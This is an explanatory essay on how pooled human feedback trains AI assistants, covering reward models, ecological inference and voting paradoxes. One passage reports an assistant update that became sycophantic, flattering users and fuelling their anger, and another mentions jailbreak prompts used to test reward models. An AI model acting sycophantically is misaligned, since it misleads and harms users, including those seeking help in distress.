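# Inferring Individual Values from Population-Level Feedback in AI Alignment

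## How many people's ratings become one score

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn language from enormous amounts of text, then learn what kind of answer to give partly from people's judgements of their answers. The people whose judgements developers record are called raters, and they may be paid workers or ordinary users. Developers usually combine many raters' judgements without regard to who gave which. They use this pooled feedback to train and rank assistants, and they often read it as evidence of what "users" want.

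"Users" can mean everyone taken together, a particular group, the whole range of opinion, or the one person typing. The distinction matters because people often disagree about what makes a good answer. Lasting differences between people's preferences are called heterogeneity, which is distinct from one person's day-to-day changes in preference. When preferences are heterogeneous, a score that is accurate about the pool can be wrong about the people in it. Before AI, social scientists faced this problem when studying elections with only district totals, as did voting theorists when designing ballots.

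### What raters give and what developers keep

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a rating, the rater scores a single answer, for instance from 1 to 7. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect a cruder rating from users who choose to press them. Developers use these recorded preferences as a proxy because, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a precise formula for a good answer. Training relies mostly on comparisons, since picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

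The best public evidence on who the raters are is now several years old. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the published documents of six model families from five companies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic's raters of the same year all lived in the United States. They chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In later documents, developers disclose almost nothing about who their raters are, and Chalkidis also found them relying more and more on AI-generated feedback. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to human workers from outside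 data platforms.

Ordinary users also supply ratings. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional training signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company also tests candidate models with a small share of users and combines their thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices into aggregate metrics.

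A good deal of information disappears between the rater's screen and the training data. OpenAI encouraged the InstructGPT raters to mark ties, then dropped the ties. Anthropic's raters could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. The company threw out the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, so a strong preference weighed no more than a moderate one. The makers of HelpSteer2, a public dataset with several raters per answer, at first released only the mean of their scores, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out. (They have since released the individual ones.)

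The record of who gave the feedback is often lost too. When someone presses a thumbs button in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, along with any custom style settings, but removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. It also does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes this as a privacy measure, and it is a reasonable one, but it means the stored feedback doesn't show whether two ratings came from the same person.

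*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which recruited 3,603 annotators in five countries and recorded what each one did. These records show that the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Simply pooling the data would count the busiest annotator's preferences nearly ten times as heavily as the median annotator's, even though nobody had chosen that weighting.

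The makers also asked annotators for their own opinion, whereas raters often follow a rubric. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could correctly pick different answers depending on the stage. It helps to distinguish choices from preferences and values. A choice is the recorded act of picking one answer over another. A preference is a person's lasting disposition to favour one kind of answer. A value is a more general concern, such as honesty or independence, that gives the person a reason for the preference.

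The dataset records only choices, so inferring a preference from it is already a guess. The Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, in *Whose Preferences?*, gives the example of two reviewers of scientific papers, one who writes 800 words per review and another who writes 400. The first is a professor with a light teaching load, and the second is a postdoc who writes reviews at midnight after a sixty-hour week, so the longer reviews may reflect more free time rather than a greater concern for thoroughness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and question whether many recorded answers express a preference at all.

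### From choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn these choices into behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people.

The developer has this model write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters choose between them. Early projects collected about 50,000 to 200,000 of these comparisons, and some later ones collected millions.

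The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number instead of a next word. The developer adjusts the model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the version it started from, since otherwise it might drift toward answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. Raters take no part in this stage, so their judgments affect the assistant only through the reward model's scores.

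To get from choices to scores the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. A score of 4 means nothing by itself, because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores and would stay the same if 10 were added to every score.

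In practice, training starts with the raters' choices and infers the scores from them. Suppose raters compare A and B a hundred times and pick A 73 times. The score gap that makes this result most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1, so the reward model learns to score A about one point above B. A real reward model does this for a huge number of prompts at once and uses what it learns to score answers that nobody has rated.

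Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative from 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the score with the change in the assistant's probabilities, so it pools raters in the same way.

### One chooser in the formula, many in the data

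The formula describes one chooser with a single r. The randomness around r represents inconsistency in that person's choices. Someone who mostly prefers A sometimes picks B, out of inattention or because the two are close. That may be a fair description of a hundred answers from one person.

The hundred answers usually come from many people. Each of them might lean toward A but sometimes pick B, or 73 of them might always pick A and 27 always pick B. Both cases produce the same 73 out of 100 and the same one-point gap. In the second case nobody is uncertain, and the score is a head count that looks like one person's mild preference. Liu and colleagues point out the assumption that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, and they warn that ignoring the differences can bias the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an everyday example in which one user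 likes a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too wordy. Neither has made a mistake, so more careful labelling would not resolve their disagreement.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but does not reach the reward model. In pooled data, this includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater had, and the day of the week if it changes what people pick.

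Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 to test the effect of missing instructions. Raters had compared answers for helpfulness in one part of the dataset and for harmlessness in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and one on the mixture, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with about 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on the mixture. The harmlessness model, however, did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to a harmless question. The two sets of raters need not have disagreed about anything, because they were answering different questions. The reward model's input did not show which question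 each rater was answering.

### Four questions about the same ratings

Their example of differences between people is a hypothetical company that makes an assistant to help high school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and have no use for the grant, so they vote for answers that leave it out, and the assistant learns to mention it less. This makes the assistant slightly better for most customers and much worse for the poorer students, who needed the information to work out how they could afford college.

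Siththaranjan and colleagues use 80% high-income customers as an illustration; the other numbers here are invented. Suppose that including the grant information makes an answer worth 10 points more to a low-income student and 1 point less to a high-income student, who has to scroll past it. Out of a hundred students, 80 vote against the information and 20 vote for it. The Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of 20/80, so the reward model scores the answer with the grant information about 1.4 points below the one without it. When there are two answers, the one most students prefer gets the higher score. When there are more, the scores rank them by Borda count, which is each answer's average rate of winning against the others.

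One can now ask four different things about these customers.

1. What does the population want on average? The usual measure is average utility, the mean over all people of how much each values an answer. Here the information comes out ahead by (20 × 10 − 80 × 1) / 100, or 1.2 points, although most people voted against it.
2. What does a subgroup want? A subgroup is a part of the population that shares a recorded trait, such as income, or shares preferences. Low-income students want the information and high-income students would rather skip it.
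3. How are wants distributed? Four-fifths of the customers are mildly against and one-fifth strongly in favour.
4. What does this person want? In the invented numbers a student's income settles the matter. Among real students it would only shift the odds. A low-income student who sent off the aid forms last month may be as bored by the grant as anyone.

The reward model's score is not an answer to any of them. It measures which answer wins more comparisons among the people the company asked, and is easy to mistake for the population average. The mistake goes unnoticed because the votes don't record how much anyone cared. If the benefit to a poorer student were 3 points instead of 10, the average would be slightly negative, at −0.2, but every vote would stay the same. The people the company asked were also its customers, who are richer than students in general, so even a correct average over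 them would be the wrong one for a public school system that wanted to adopt the assistant.

Liu and colleagues see the central statistical difficulty as deciding which of these targets to estimate, more than building a more elaborate model. In practice, people tend to skip this decision. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, its tests seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' signals. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI later wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The test result may well have been accurate about the average trial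 user, but it could not show how the model treated someone who had come to it in distress.

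## What group totals reveal about the members of a group

Suppose a company knows what share of its users in each country approve of its assistant and what share are students. It wants to know whether students are more likely to approve than other users. If no record links a user's approval to whether that user is a student, the company has to infer the answer from the country totals.

Statisticians call this ecological inference, because the totals usually describe places. Cho and Manski (2008) point out in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* that epidemiologists use it when they have disease rates for counties but no patient records, and economists use it when they have regional sales but no receipts. Its most familiar use is in elections, where ballots are secret and precincts publish only totals. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) write in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological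 Inference* that US voting-rights cases widely rely on it to judge whether Black and white voters support different candidates.

### Birthplace and literacy in 1930

We can't reliably tell whether students approve more than other people do by checking whether approval is higher in countries with more students. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) that this kind of inference can be badly wrong.

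Robinson used the 1930 US census, which recorded each person's birthplace and whether they were literate, so the true relationship was available for comparison. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born people in each of the 48 states with the percentage of illiterate people there, as a researcher without individual records would have to do. The correlation was −0.526 across the states and −0.619 across nine large regional divisions. Anyone with only the totals would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born, and the correlation would have looked much stronger than the true one.

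This happened because most immigrants had settled in the North and West, where the native-born had better schools, and few had settled in the South, where many native-born people had little schooling. States with many immigrants had low illiteracy because of their other residents. Researchers now use the term ecological fallacy for the mistake of treating a relationship between places as one between people. It is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses once a third variable is held fixed.

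In Robinson's other example, the group correlations had the same sign as the individual correlation but were much larger. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across persons, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. Larger areas tend to give larger correlations because averaging over more people removes more of the individual variation. A company that compares whole countries is therefore likely to find much stronger correlations than exist among its individual users.

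### Two unknowns for every total

Robinson traced the problem to a simple fact about tables, which is that the row and column totals do not determine the numbers inside. For approval rates the link between the totals and the inside is the accounting identity. If every user belongs to either subgroup A or subgroup B, then in any region

overall approval = (A's share of users × approval among A) + (B's share of users × approval among B)

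Take two equally large regions, East and West. In East, A makes up 20% of users and 50% of all users approve of the assistant. In West, A makes up 80% of users and 80% of all users approve. So

East: 50% = 0.2 × (A's approval in East) + 0.8 × (B's approval in East)

West: 80% = 0.8 × (A's approval in West) + 0.2 × (B's approval in West)

Across both regions, 65% of users approve, and this figure requires no assumptions. The company knows what its users want on average, as far as a yes-or-no vote can measure it. It knows much less about the subgroups, because there are four unknown rates and only two equations. Cho and Manski explain that more regions would not help by themselves, because each adds one equation and two unknowns. The subgroup rates are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine them uniquely.

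### Bounds without assumptions

The totals do limit what the subgroup rates can be. In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out how to find the lowest and highest rates that a set of totals allows. A's approval rate is lowest if every B user approves and A supplies only the approvals left over, and highest if as many of the approvals as possible came from A.

In East, A is small enough that its approval rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. B's possible range is narrower. If every A user approves, they supply 20 of the 50 percentage points, and the other 30 come from B. Since B makes up 80% of users, its approval rate is 30/80, or 37.5%. If no A user approves, all 50 points come from B and its rate is 62.5%. In West, B is the small group, so its rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while A's must be between 75% and 100%.

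One-fifth of A users live in East and four-fifths in West. A's overall approval is therefore at least 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, and at most 100%. The same calculation for B gives 30% to 70%. Each subgroup contains half of all users, so the two rates must average 65%, and every extra percentage point for A means one less for B.

At one end of the range, A approves at 60% and B at 70%, so the totals don't settle even which group approves more. In that case, nobody in A approves in East while 62.5% of B do, and in West 75% of A and everyone in B approve. B likes the assistant more in both regions, yet approval is higher where A is more common. Something like this could happen if the assistant were far better at the language people speak in West, so that everyone there rated it more highly. The reversal is only just possible, though, because it requires fewer than a quarter of A users in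 East to approve. A company might know enough about those users to dismiss the idea, but it would then be relying on that knowledge as well as the totals.

Bounds tend to be narrow for a large subgroup and wide for a small one. Cho and Manski reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of about 410,000 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were not white. Those totals alone imply that the share of white women who worked in domestic service was between 1.6% and 8.8%, but the share of nonwhite women could be anything from 0% to 100%. Such wide bounds for small subgroups are a problem for anyone worried about pooled feedback, because minorities are the people it is most likely to misrepresent.

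Real data can be just as uninformative. In *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, Moon (2025) used school-district totals to bound the differences in pass rates between groups of students in Rhode Island. The bounds were very wide, and assuming that some groups do at least as well as others narrowed them only slightly. Bounds become tight when nearly everyone in a region belongs to the same group. For example, if all of a business client's users belong to group A, the client's approval rate is exactly group A's rate at that client.

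### Goodman's line

When the bounds are too wide to act on, researchers add an assumption. The most common method is still Leo Goodman's regression, also from 1953, which assumes that each subgroup has the same approval rate in every region. The two regions then give two equations for two unknowns, the approval rates of A and B.

A graph of approval against A's share of users shows the solution. Between East and West, A's share rises by 60 points and approval by 30, so approval rises by half a point for each extra point in A's share. Extending the line through them gives 90% approval in a region where everyone belongs to A and 40% in a region where nobody does. Goodman's regression therefore estimates that 90% of A and 40% of B approve. With many regions, the researcher fits the best line through all of them and reads off the two ends.

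Goodman did not recommend this as a general method, and thought it could work only "in very special circumstances". Other assumptions fit the same line. The neighbourhood model, for example, assumes that A and B always agree within a region, and that people in West simply like the assistant more. Then 50% of each subgroup approves in East and 80% in West, which gives A an overall rate of 74% and B a rate of 56%. The gap between the subgroups is now 18 points instead of 50, although the totals are the same.

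Data from a hundred more regions might not settle the matter. If they all lay on the same line, Goodman's assumption would fit them perfectly, but so would the assumption that A and B agree everywhere and that everyone's approval rises with A's share. If they did not lie on a line, at least the strict version of Goodman's assumption would not fit. This happened with the Rhode Island data, where Moon found no set of pass rates that was the same in every district and also matched the totals.

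A line fitted to group totals can even slope the wrong way. When the segregationist George Wallace ran for US president in 1968, counties with more Black residents gave him fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina. Anyone who extended the North Carolina line would infer that Black voters preferred Wallace, but a survey at the time found that 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had chosen him. Kuriwaki and McCartan explain that white support for Wallace in North Carolina was highest in areas where relatively more Black people lived.

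Goodman's line can also give impossible percentages. If approval in West were 95% instead of 80%, the estimate for A would be 110%. In real data from part of Wisconsin in 2020, the line implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had also voted for the local Republican candidate for the House of Representatives.

### King's model and its critics

The political scientist Gary King published a model in 1997 that combines the line with the bounds. It starts from each region's accounting identity, which allows only certain pairs of rates. In East, the pairs run from 0% of A and 62.5% of B to 100% of A and 37.5% of B. On a graph with A's rate on one axis and B's on the other, these pairs form a line segment, and West's pairs form another. The segments cross at 90% for A and 40% for B, which is Goodman's answer.

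With many regions, the segments will not all cross at one point. King assumes that the true pairs form a bell-shaped cloud around a common centre, trimmed to keep every rate between 0% and 100%. The model estimates this cloud from all the segments together, then uses it to find the most likely part of each region's segment. This gives a separate estimate for each region and rules out impossible ones. The extra information often makes the overall estimate more accurate.

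The main objection to King's model is that it assumes the same cloud for every region, whatever A's share of the users. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this amounts to Goodman's assumption with random variation added. If A users are more enthusiastic in regions where they are more common, King's model goes wrong for the same reason as the line. The model's estimates for individual regions also depend on the assumed shape of the cloud, including how A's and B's rates tend to vary together.

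Jiang, King and colleagues later relaxed the assumption in *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (2020). They let a subgroup's rate vary linearly with its share of the region, and their method gives bounds instead of a single estimate. They tested it on 8,430 datasets with known true answers, while earlier researchers had about a dozen.

### Coarsening at random

Goodman's assumption is stronger than it has to be. A's approval can vary from region to region without causing trouble, as long as it does not vary along with A's share. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, weaken it further with the help of covariates, which are other measured characteristics of a region, such as income or age. Their condition is called coarsening at random, where coarsening means the loss of detail when individual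 records become totals. It can be written as

expected subgroup rates, given covariates, subgroup shares and region size = expected subgroup rates, given covariates alone

Among regions with the same covariate values, learning that one has more A users, or more people, should not change the best guess about how A users or B users behave there.

Without covariates this is hard to believe. It would mean that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences on average as white voters in Fairmount, a town of 720 people in rural Georgia, or that a poor person in Los Angeles breathes the same air on average as a poor person in rural Montana. A company studying approval by country would at least want covariates for how well the assistant handles the local language and which version people there use.

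McCartan and Kuriwaki then estimate the subgroup rates with a regression in which each rate can depend on the covariates. The regression predicts what approval would be in each region if all its users belonged to A. They average these predictions, giving more weight to regions with more A users. They also estimate a set of weights that corrects for errors in the regression. In theory, the result is still unbiased if either the regression or this set of weights is wrong, but not if both are.

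Adding covariates makes the condition more plausible but can leave less variation to learn from. In the Wallace example, counties where enslaved people made up a similar share of the population in 1860 also had similar shares of Black residents in 1968, so comparing only those counties would leave hardly any variation to fit a line to. A company would have the same difficulty if all the countries with many students had also received a newer version of its assistant.

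### How wrong could the estimate be?

Nobody can check coarsening at random from totals, since the check would require the very rates that are missing. McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore ask how strong an omitted covariate would have to be to change the answer. They prove a limit on the resulting bias:

size of bias ≤ ρ × S × C<sub>γ</sub> × C<sub>α</sub>

Here S is a scaling factor estimated from the data, and ρ is a correlation that can be at most 1. C<sub>γ</sub> measures how much of the unexplained variation in the regions' outcomes the omitted covariate accounts for. C<sub>α</sub> is harder to interpret, but very roughly it measures the same thing for the subgroup's share. An omitted covariate can cause a large bias only if it is related to both the outcomes and the subgroup's share. The researchers also calculate a robustness value, which is the smallest strength of these two relationships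 that could produce a bias of a given size.

They tried this on fine-particle air pollution in 31,853 US ZIP code areas. Among people with incomes under $20,000, they estimated that non-white residents were exposed to 1.82 micrograms per cubic metre more than white residents. The robustness value was only 0.017, which means that a covariate explaining less than about 1.7% on both measures could not erase the difference, but a stronger one might. To see whether such a covariate was plausible, they left out the ones they had, one at a time. The estimate may well be right, but it is fragile, because a covariate as important as geographic location could easily have reversed it, though one as important as education or poverty probably would not have.

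### Tests against known answers

The best evidence about these methods comes from the rare cases where individual records exist alongside the totals. Florida's voter registration records, for example, include each voter's race and party. McCartan and Kuriwaki used only the totals from 1,759 precincts around Miami to estimate the share of Republicans in each racial group, then compared their estimates with the records.

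Goodman's regression overestimated the Republican share by 9 percentage points among both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative shares for Black and Asian voters. With a full set of covariates, the new method missed by 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters was much less certain because there were few of them. The covariates probably helped partly because Cuban Americans are unusually Republican. In neighbourhoods where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere.

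King's model was not part of the Miami comparison, but the researchers tested it on 1,000 artificial datasets generated from King's own assumptions plus covariates that affected both the subgroup shares and the outcomes. Without the covariates, the model's typical error was about 5 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 25% of the time. With the covariates, the error fell to 1.5 points, close to the new method's 1.3, but the intervals still understated the uncertainty, containing the truth only 72% of the time.

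The results were less encouraging in North Carolina, where the voter file shows that 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters are registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. When Kuriwaki and McCartan hid the individual records, King's model estimated the gap at 72 points. The method that had done well in Miami reduced the error by only 6 points, even with covariates for income, education, age, population density and distance to a city. Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters in mixed ones, and the heavily Black precincts have the most influence on the estimate for Black voters.

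The same pair also studied people who vote for one party for president and the other for the House. Anonymous ballot records from 63 districts gave the true number of these split votes, which the methods mostly underestimated. In the Wisconsin example, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican for the House, but Goodman's line gave an estimate of 9%. Biden voters were least likely to split their vote in precincts where almost everyone voted for him, and those precincts again had the most influence on the estimate.

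In both cases the estimates made people look more typical of their group than they were. Something similar could easily happen with AI feedback if students who live among other students have more typical student tastes. This is a guess, but if true, it would be a reason to distrust an estimate that found A and B to be very different.

### Assuming a direction instead of a size

Researchers often have some idea of an effect's direction without knowing its size. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this alone can narrow the bounds a good deal.

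Their method depends on how approval differs between A and B users in the same region, and between members of the same subgroup in different regions. The neighbourhood model assumes that A and B users in the same region approve equally, so it underestimates the gap between the subgroups if A users approve more than their B neighbours. Goodman's regression assumes that approval within each subgroup is unrelated to how common A is in a region, so it overestimates the gap if both subgroups approve more where A is more common.

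Goodman's regression and the neighbourhood model cannot both be right unless every region contains only one subgroup or the true gap is zero. But suppose the two differences run in the same direction, so that if A users approve more than their neighbours, everyone also approves more where A is common. Elzayn and colleagues call this contextual reinforcement. Under this assumption, the truth must lie between the two estimates. In the example, A's approval is between 74% and 90% and B's is between 40% and 56%. The possible gap narrows from between −10 and 70 points to between 18 and 50, so A must be the more favourable subgroup.

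Friends' habits or local policies might produce this pattern, for example if students taught each other and the people around them to get more out of the assistant. The assumption fails if the assistant is better in West for unrelated reasons and A users are harder to please. This happens when 60% of A and 70% of B approve, because B is more favourable within each region but both subgroups are more favourable where A is common.

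The researchers used the method to estimate the difference in Covid-19 vaccination rates between Republican voters and other voters in the United States. For each of 3,115 counties, they had the share of residents with at least one dose by the end of 2021 and the share of voters who had backed the Republican presidential candidate in 2020.

Without assumptions, the Republican rate could have been anywhere from 77.4 points lower to 52.8 points higher. The estimate from Goodman's regression was 47.9 points lower, and the estimate from the neighbourhood model was 5.5 points lower. If contextual reinforcement is assumed, the gap had to lie between those two estimates, so Republicans had the lower rate. This interval is about a third as wide as the original one, but still very wide for anyone who needs to know the size of the gap.

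Elzayn and colleagues had good reason for this assumption. They matched voter registrations to health records for about 1.3 million people. Republicans had lower vaccination rates than Democrats in similar counties, and members of both parties had lower rates in more Republican counties. The matched records contained far fewer vaccinations than the official county figures, so they would have given poor estimates of the rates themselves. But the method needed only the direction of these two differences, which an imperfect sample can be good enough to show.

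### Which feedback arrives as totals

The regions in ecological inference can be business clients or months as well as places. A developer might have thumbs-up rates by country, client or month, and know who its users are only from a separate survey. If it combines the two to work out what students or older people want, it is making an ecological inference.

Coarsening at random would be doubtful in all these cases. An assistant may be better in some countries' languages than in others. Business clients can give it their own instructions, so a client with many A users may in effect offer a different product. Monthly figures can be affected by developers updating their models. If an update comes out in September, when students return from their holidays, approval may rise because of the update rather than the students.

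The subgroup shares also have to describe the people who gave the feedback. Suppose that A users press the thumbs buttons twice as often as B users do. In East, A users are 20% of users but supply a third of the ratings. In West, they supply eight-ninths. With these corrected shares, Goodman's line gives 86% for A and 32% for B instead of 90% and 40%. A company that took the subgroup shares from a survey of all users would not notice the mistake.

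A small survey that asked people both whether they approve and which subgroup they belong to would often be more useful than totals from many more countries. Even a survey too small or unrepresentative to measure the approval rates well might show whether A users approve more than B users in the same country, which would narrow the bounds.

Unlike group totals, the comparisons used to train reward models are usually individual records. If each record includes the rater's country or age, as in the Community Alignment dataset, a developer can average the choices within each subgroup and doesn't need ecological inference. If the records include nothing about the raters, the developer doesn't know who made each choice, which raises separate questions, such as how many people could have a given answer as their favourite.

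No method based on totals can determine whether a particular user approves, unless everyone or no one in that user's subgroup does. If A's true approval rate is 90%, a company that treats every A user as satisfied will be wrong about one in ten of them and won't know which ones.

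## Majorities and averages that match nobody

Ecological inference has to make up for missing records. But even when a company knows who cast every vote, and nobody misread an answer or pressed the wrong button, the pooled result can misdescribe the people who voted. Voting theorists and statisticians have long known small examples of this. Four of them apply to AI feedback if we treat raters as voters, and answers, features of answers or whole models as candidates.

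### Majorities that go round in a circle

Ana, Ben and Chloe rank three answers to the same prompt. Ana's order is A, B, C. Ben's is B, C, A, and Chloe's is C, A, B. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Whichever answer the company picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

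No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, since each wins three of its six comparisons, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one. The equal scores are a reasonable summary of the average, because every answer comes first once, second once and last once. But they are wrong about how preferences are distributed and about what each person wants, because they look like indifference when all three people have a strict order.

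Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. With three answers, they found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, assuming that raters draw their rankings at random, so that a person's favourite reveals nothing about how that person ranks the rest.

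Real tastes are usually more orderly than those in Condorcet's example, where every answer is some rater's last choice. Suppose that three answers differ only in length, and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Then no rater ranks the middle answer last. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities among an odd number of such raters never cycle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. Cycles are therefore more of a worry when answers differ in several ways.

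The same cycle can arise with a single rater, with features of the answers in place of voters. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity. A rater who always prefers the answer that is better on two of the three will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used a similar idea to build test sets from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The paper searched for cycles deliberately, so its test sets do not show how common they are.

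A developer has to look at the win rate for each pair of answers to notice a cycle, because the fitted scores don't show it. To learn whether three consistent people or one inconsistent person produced the cycle, the developer also needs the same rater to compare all three pairs.

### Passing every test and pleasing nobody

Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe check one answer against a rubric and should approve it only if it is accurate, safe and clear. Ana thinks it fails only on clarity, Ben only on safety and Chloe only on accuracy. Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so a developer who takes the majority on each will record that the answer meets all three. None of the raters holds that view, and all of them would reject the answer.

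In the discursive dilemma, most members of a group accept each premise of an argument, but most reject its conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Most think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work, and most think they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee doubts one of the three, so they all vote against the sacrifice. This happens because each majority is a different pair of employees, and nobody belongs to all three.

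List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, treat all people alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements, so the developer has to give up at least one of these conditions. It can let the votes on the criteria decide, which means approving the answer, or let the votes on the overall verdict decide, which means rejecting it. It can also require larger majorities and leave some questions open. With four linked questions (the three criteria and the verdict), requiring more than three-quarters of the votes prevents contradictions. In this example, that would leave every criterion undecided and keep only the unanimous rejection.

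The developer cannot detect the problem from the totals for each criterion, because they would be the same if Ana and Ben had voted yes on everything and Chloe no on everything. In that case, the answer should pass by two to one. The developer needs to keep each rater's three votes together or also ask for an overall verdict.

A majority result that matches nobody's views is less troubling when the features are matters of taste. If the three votes were about bullet points, a worked example and a closing question, an answer with all three would match no one's wishes exactly, but it would match each person's preference on two of the three.

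### Winning on every feature and losing overall

With five people, the same procedure can leave most of them worse off than if the company had done the opposite. A company asks five users about the same three features and gets these votes:

| User | Bullet points | Worked example | Closing question | Matches with YYY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | N | N | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | N | Y | N | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | N | N | Y | 1 of 3 |
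| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |

Every feature wins by three to two, so the company adopts all of them. Users 4 and 5 are on the winning side every time, while users 1, 2 and 3 each supply the deciding vote for one feature and get two they didn't want. If all features matter equally to them, these three users would rather have none of the features, and they are a majority. This is Anscombe's paradox, from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). A company could easily produce this by testing each feature in a separate experiment and releasing all the winners.

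The company chose well by one measure, since the adopted package satisfies 9 of the 15 individual wishes and the opposite package satisfies only 6. Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, point out that following the majority on each feature always satisfies the most wishes in total. They looked for compromises that a majority would also support. In this example, dropping the closing question satisfies 8 wishes, and four of the five users get their preference on at least two features.

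However, this compromise would lose a direct vote against the full package by three to two, because the two differ only in the closing question and three users want it. The full package would lose to having no features, and having no features would lose to the compromise by two to one, with two users indifferent. These majority preferences form another Condorcet cycle.

The totals can sometimes rule out Anscombe's paradox. It cannot occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters, and *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends this rule to features of unequal importance. Here the majorities average only 60%, so the totals are not enough to tell whether the paradox occurs. Three users who wanted every feature and two who wanted none would produce the same totals, and most users would then be completely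 satisfied.

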